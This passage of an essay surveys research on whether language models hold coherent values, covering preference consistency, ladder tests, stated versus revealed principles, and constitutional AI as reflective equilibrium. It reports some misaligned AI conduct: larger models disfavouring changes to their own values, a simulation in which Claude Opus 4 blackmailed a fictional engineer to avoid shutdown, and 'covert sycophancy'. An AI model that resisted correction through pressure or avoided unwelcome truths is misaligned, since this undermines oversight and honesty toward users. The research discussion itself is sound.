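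*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questions a more disturbing result from the same study. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

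This could mean that the ranking of countries comes from forcing an indifferent model to choose. Or the model may have learned to give the respectable answer when one is available, while still favouring some countries over others. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright. Comparing unequal numbers of lives would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a model that valued all lives equally should save ten Americans rather than one Japanese person. The exchange rates Mazeika and colleagues report draw on outcomes with different numbers of lives, so arbitrary tie-breaking explains them less convincingly. But those rates come from curves fitted to many choices, and Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of estimating rates, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

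Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of a worded answer, often moved a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed across seven languages, or when questions were misspelled or rephrased, or when the options had different labels.

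These findings are compatible. A model can rank 500 very different outcomes in much the same order each time and still waver on a contested opinion. A high correlation shows that the broad ordering is stable, but an AI adviser would mostly face close calls. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), one of several later papers on the issue, cites work by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how the models were asked.

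### Are newer models more coherent?

Nobody in these experiments receives a parrot or loses a life, so the models' answers have no consequences for them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The most capable were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from the website Quora. In another they chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of paid work, and started on the one they had picked. (The researchers cut these answers short to save money, but the models didn't know that they would.)

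More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences among questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. However, some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position on the page. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that would choose the same position at least 76% of the time when the options were evenly matched, the correlation for questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60. For the professional tasks, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

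Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Mazeika and colleagues would treat much of the same behaviour as indifference and average it out. To predict what a deployed model will do, it makes sense to count position effects, since its options will be presented in some order. For value extrapolation it makes more sense to remove them, because nobody would want an AI's later values to depend on which option was presented first.

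*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) sets a harder test using outcomes from Mazeika's study. A model that prefers a new village clinic to a new library should still prefer the clinic if the clinic becomes better. Ajayi and colleagues made seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and kept 100 of these "ladders" after checks by people and by another model. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about each pair 20 times. A ladder passes against an alternative only if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

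| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in both conditions. Letting a model reason before answering improved its score more than using a larger model did. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are.

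Their test is strict because one reversal anywhere on a ladder fails the whole ladder. If reversals were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean that about 8.5% of steps went the wrong way. A test for cycles among three unrelated outcomes can easily miss errors of this size. The table covers three sizes of one model family, but Ajayi and colleagues also tested other closed and open-weight models and report that coherence didn't appear to follow from capability. Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend for questions across their 20 models, perhaps because cycle counts and ladder tests measure different things. A model could have very few cycles and still respond unreliably when an option gets slightly better, and reflection on values often depends on such differences.

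### Do models know what they value?

A model has to state its principles before it can revise them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can state their principles for medical decisions. They gave a model a patient's details and asked it, in separate conversations, how likely an illness was and whether it would diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

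Leaving deferral aside, suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever it puts the probability at 20% or more. At exactly 20%, the expected cost of missing the illness must equal the expected cost of a false alarm:

0.2 × cost of a missed illness = 0.8 × cost of a false alarm.

The model therefore acts as if missing the illness were four times as bad as a false alarm. If it answers that a missed illness is ten times as bad, that answer doesn't match its behavior, because it should then have started diagnosing the illness at a probability of about 9%.

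Yamin and colleagues tested two settings of GPT-5, along with DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with a single set of costs, but all of them struggled to report those costs and to adopt a different set when told to. The method depends on the model acting on the probability it reports, though asking for the probability in other ways made little difference.

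Wang and colleagues found a habit that a model might not report. The models they tested avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one with a more welcome answer only about one time in seven. They call this covert sycophancy, but caution that some other feature of the questions might explain it. If a model avoids these questions but lists honesty among its principles, it won't discover the conflict by reflecting on the list alone. It would also need to see a record of its own choices.

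### What happens when a model thinks again

The ladder experiment suggests that a little reasoning makes choices more consistent with each other, but reasoning can also change the choices themselves. Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters that expressed different cultural values, such as a long-term or a short-term outlook. Asking for a rationale before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions they tested.

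When someone starts to reflect, we would expect their views to change and become more coherent. Maria changed her mind about promises to make her views fit together. But she also reached a point where further thought changed nothing, and a single round of reasoning can't show whether a model would reach such a point. Neither experiment asks a model to revise its principles and verdicts together over repeated rounds.

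A test of that kind could ask a model for its principles and its verdicts on a set of cases, show it the conflicts, and let it revise either. The researchers would repeat this until a full round changed nothing. They would need to start some rounds in a new conversation, because a model that can see its previous answers may settle by repeating them. They could also present the same arguments in different orders, since Tess ended in different places depending on which argument she encountered first. In some runs they could hint that a principle was too strict, and in others that it was too lax. If the model's final view followed the hint, the test would have measured its agreeableness.

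Mazeika and colleagues tested how models regard changes to their own values. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model liked each future. In larger models, dislike of a reversal was more closely tied to the strength of the original preference. They interpret this as growing opposition to value changes, but stress that it doesn't show that present models actively resist them.

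The reversals came without any reasons, so they resemble Omar's pill more than his month of thought. A thoughtful person would also object to waking up with her deepest preferences reversed, but she might welcome an argument against one of them. So the experiment can't distinguish a model that would keep its values whatever the argument from one that would give them up for a good reason.

### Is training a search for reflective equilibrium?

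Attempts to build something like reflective equilibrium into machines predate language models. In the 2000s, Michael and Susan Anderson developed programs, including the medical adviser MedEthEx, that learned principles from ethicists' verdicts on cases. Such learning is only half of reflective equilibrium as Goodman described it, because a principle must also be able to overturn a verdict.

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that language model training already resembles this method. Developers start with many contradictory human judgments, filter them, introduce general principles, test the results and repeat. The closest parallel is constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles. Brophy thinks the comparison could make training easier to justify, though he offers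 it as a heuristic and accepts that models may lack consciousness and genuine understanding.

One weak point in the analogy is how judgments are filtered. Rawls wanted judgments from people who were calm and informed and had no stake in the result. In a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and the model is rewarded for producing answers they like. Many of those ratings would fail Rawls's conditions. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that raters reward agreement more reliably than correction, especially when a correction threatens their identity or beliefs.

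A fixed training objective does not by itself rule out reflective equilibrium, which revises principles and judgments in light of each other. The agents in the Beisbart model optimise a fixed objective, the achievement function, and still revise both, because their principles are among the things that may change and changing them sometimes raises the score. A more basic objection to constitutional AI is that it revises only the model's answers. The answers change to suit the principles, but a bad answer that follows from a principle is never treated as a reason to revise the principle. Brophy makes much the same criticism. He observes that a model may reinterpret its constitution, as a court does, but can't amend it, and he recommends letting principles change as well.

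Developers can rewrite a constitution after seeing how a model behaves, and the whole process, including the developers, may then come close to reflective equilibrium. But the developers, not the model, weigh a principle against a verdict and decide which to give up. The model inherits their conclusions, much as a child might learn a rule about promises from Maria without having met the cyclist.

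Some writers use the term in a weaker sense. In *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, Asscher and Musolesi (2026) describe an equilibrium between professional ethics, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality, and general morality. They mean the compromise a model reaches in a particular case, which needn't lead it to revise either set of ethics.

### Endorsement or trained agreement?

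According to Brophy, developers have mostly aimed for models that are helpful, harmless and honest, without basing those aims on a worked-out moral theory. A developer might also hope that a model would endorse its values after careful thought, because a model that merely complies may stop complying under pressure. Brophy cites a May 2025 simulation in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

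A model trained on a constitution may give a thoughtful yes when asked whether it agrees with the document on reflection. This is very weak evidence of endorsement, because the training would probably produce that answer whether or not the document deserved agreement. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on about 10,000 questions to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. They report that this reduced its political bias and carried over to new situations. If similar training could instil the preferences of a very different assembly, the model's approval of either set would be weak evidence in that set's favour.

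A developer could train copies of one model on different constitutions, including one with a serious flaw, and ask each copy to examine its own constitution. If every copy approved of whatever it had been taught, the approval would be a product of training. If the copy with the flawed constitution found the flaw and proposed a sensible repair, while the others left their sound principles alone, that would be some evidence that the model responds to reasons. The evidence would be stronger if the model found the flaw without a hint, and if its later choices followed the repaired principle.

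A model can endorse its values even though its capacity to criticise them also came from training. People learn to reason from parents and teachers, and few would conclude that they never endorse anything. But this comparison doesn't show that the model's standards of criticism are good. Training may have shaped those standards along with the values they assess, as the cult shaped its member's idea of how to form values. A model could pass by finding every inconsistency in its constitution and still overlook a cruelty that was consistent with the rest of it.

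### Aiming for less than extrapolation

Some recent proposals don't rely on what people or machines would value after ideal reflection. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI to be competent within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, an AI could adapt to the many legitimate ways people balance competing values. It couldn't violate the constraints to gain some other benefit, so it couldn't tell a patient a comforting lie even if the lie made her more likely to take her medicine.

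Kazeev and Phan consider a small step towards extrapolation, which is to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. This improves on ordinary feedback, they say, but people's existing beliefs may distort their answers, and the method still makes accuracy depend on preference. Kazeev and Phan would rather check an AI's factual claims against the world.

This is a good argument about facts, but it is less convincing about the choice of constraints, because no measurement shows that honesty should outrank kindness. Kazeev and Phan defend the constraints as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. They therefore still use a modest form of extrapolation, but only once, to choose a few limits, instead of asking an AI to work out a complete set of values. This has fewer places to go wrong, but people who reject a constraint can still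 ask whose reflection produced it.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should help people flourish, but not according to a single idealised picture of the good life. They would let users and communities decide what an AI should help them become. For example, someone who wishes she didn't want cake could ask an assistant to help her resist it, while someone else could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions. They distinguish guidance that a person consents to from goals that others define or enforce on that person's behalf. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper isn't a statement of company policy.

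Their proposal relies on Mary's present meta-preferences, so nobody has to compute what an ideal Mary would want, but any mistakes in those meta-preferences remain. If she asks the assistant to help her become thinner than is healthy, it has to choose between her stated goal and her flourishing. If the assistant guides her for years, it will also influence the goals she later asks it to serve, so her initial consent can't by itself show that the later changes were legitimate.
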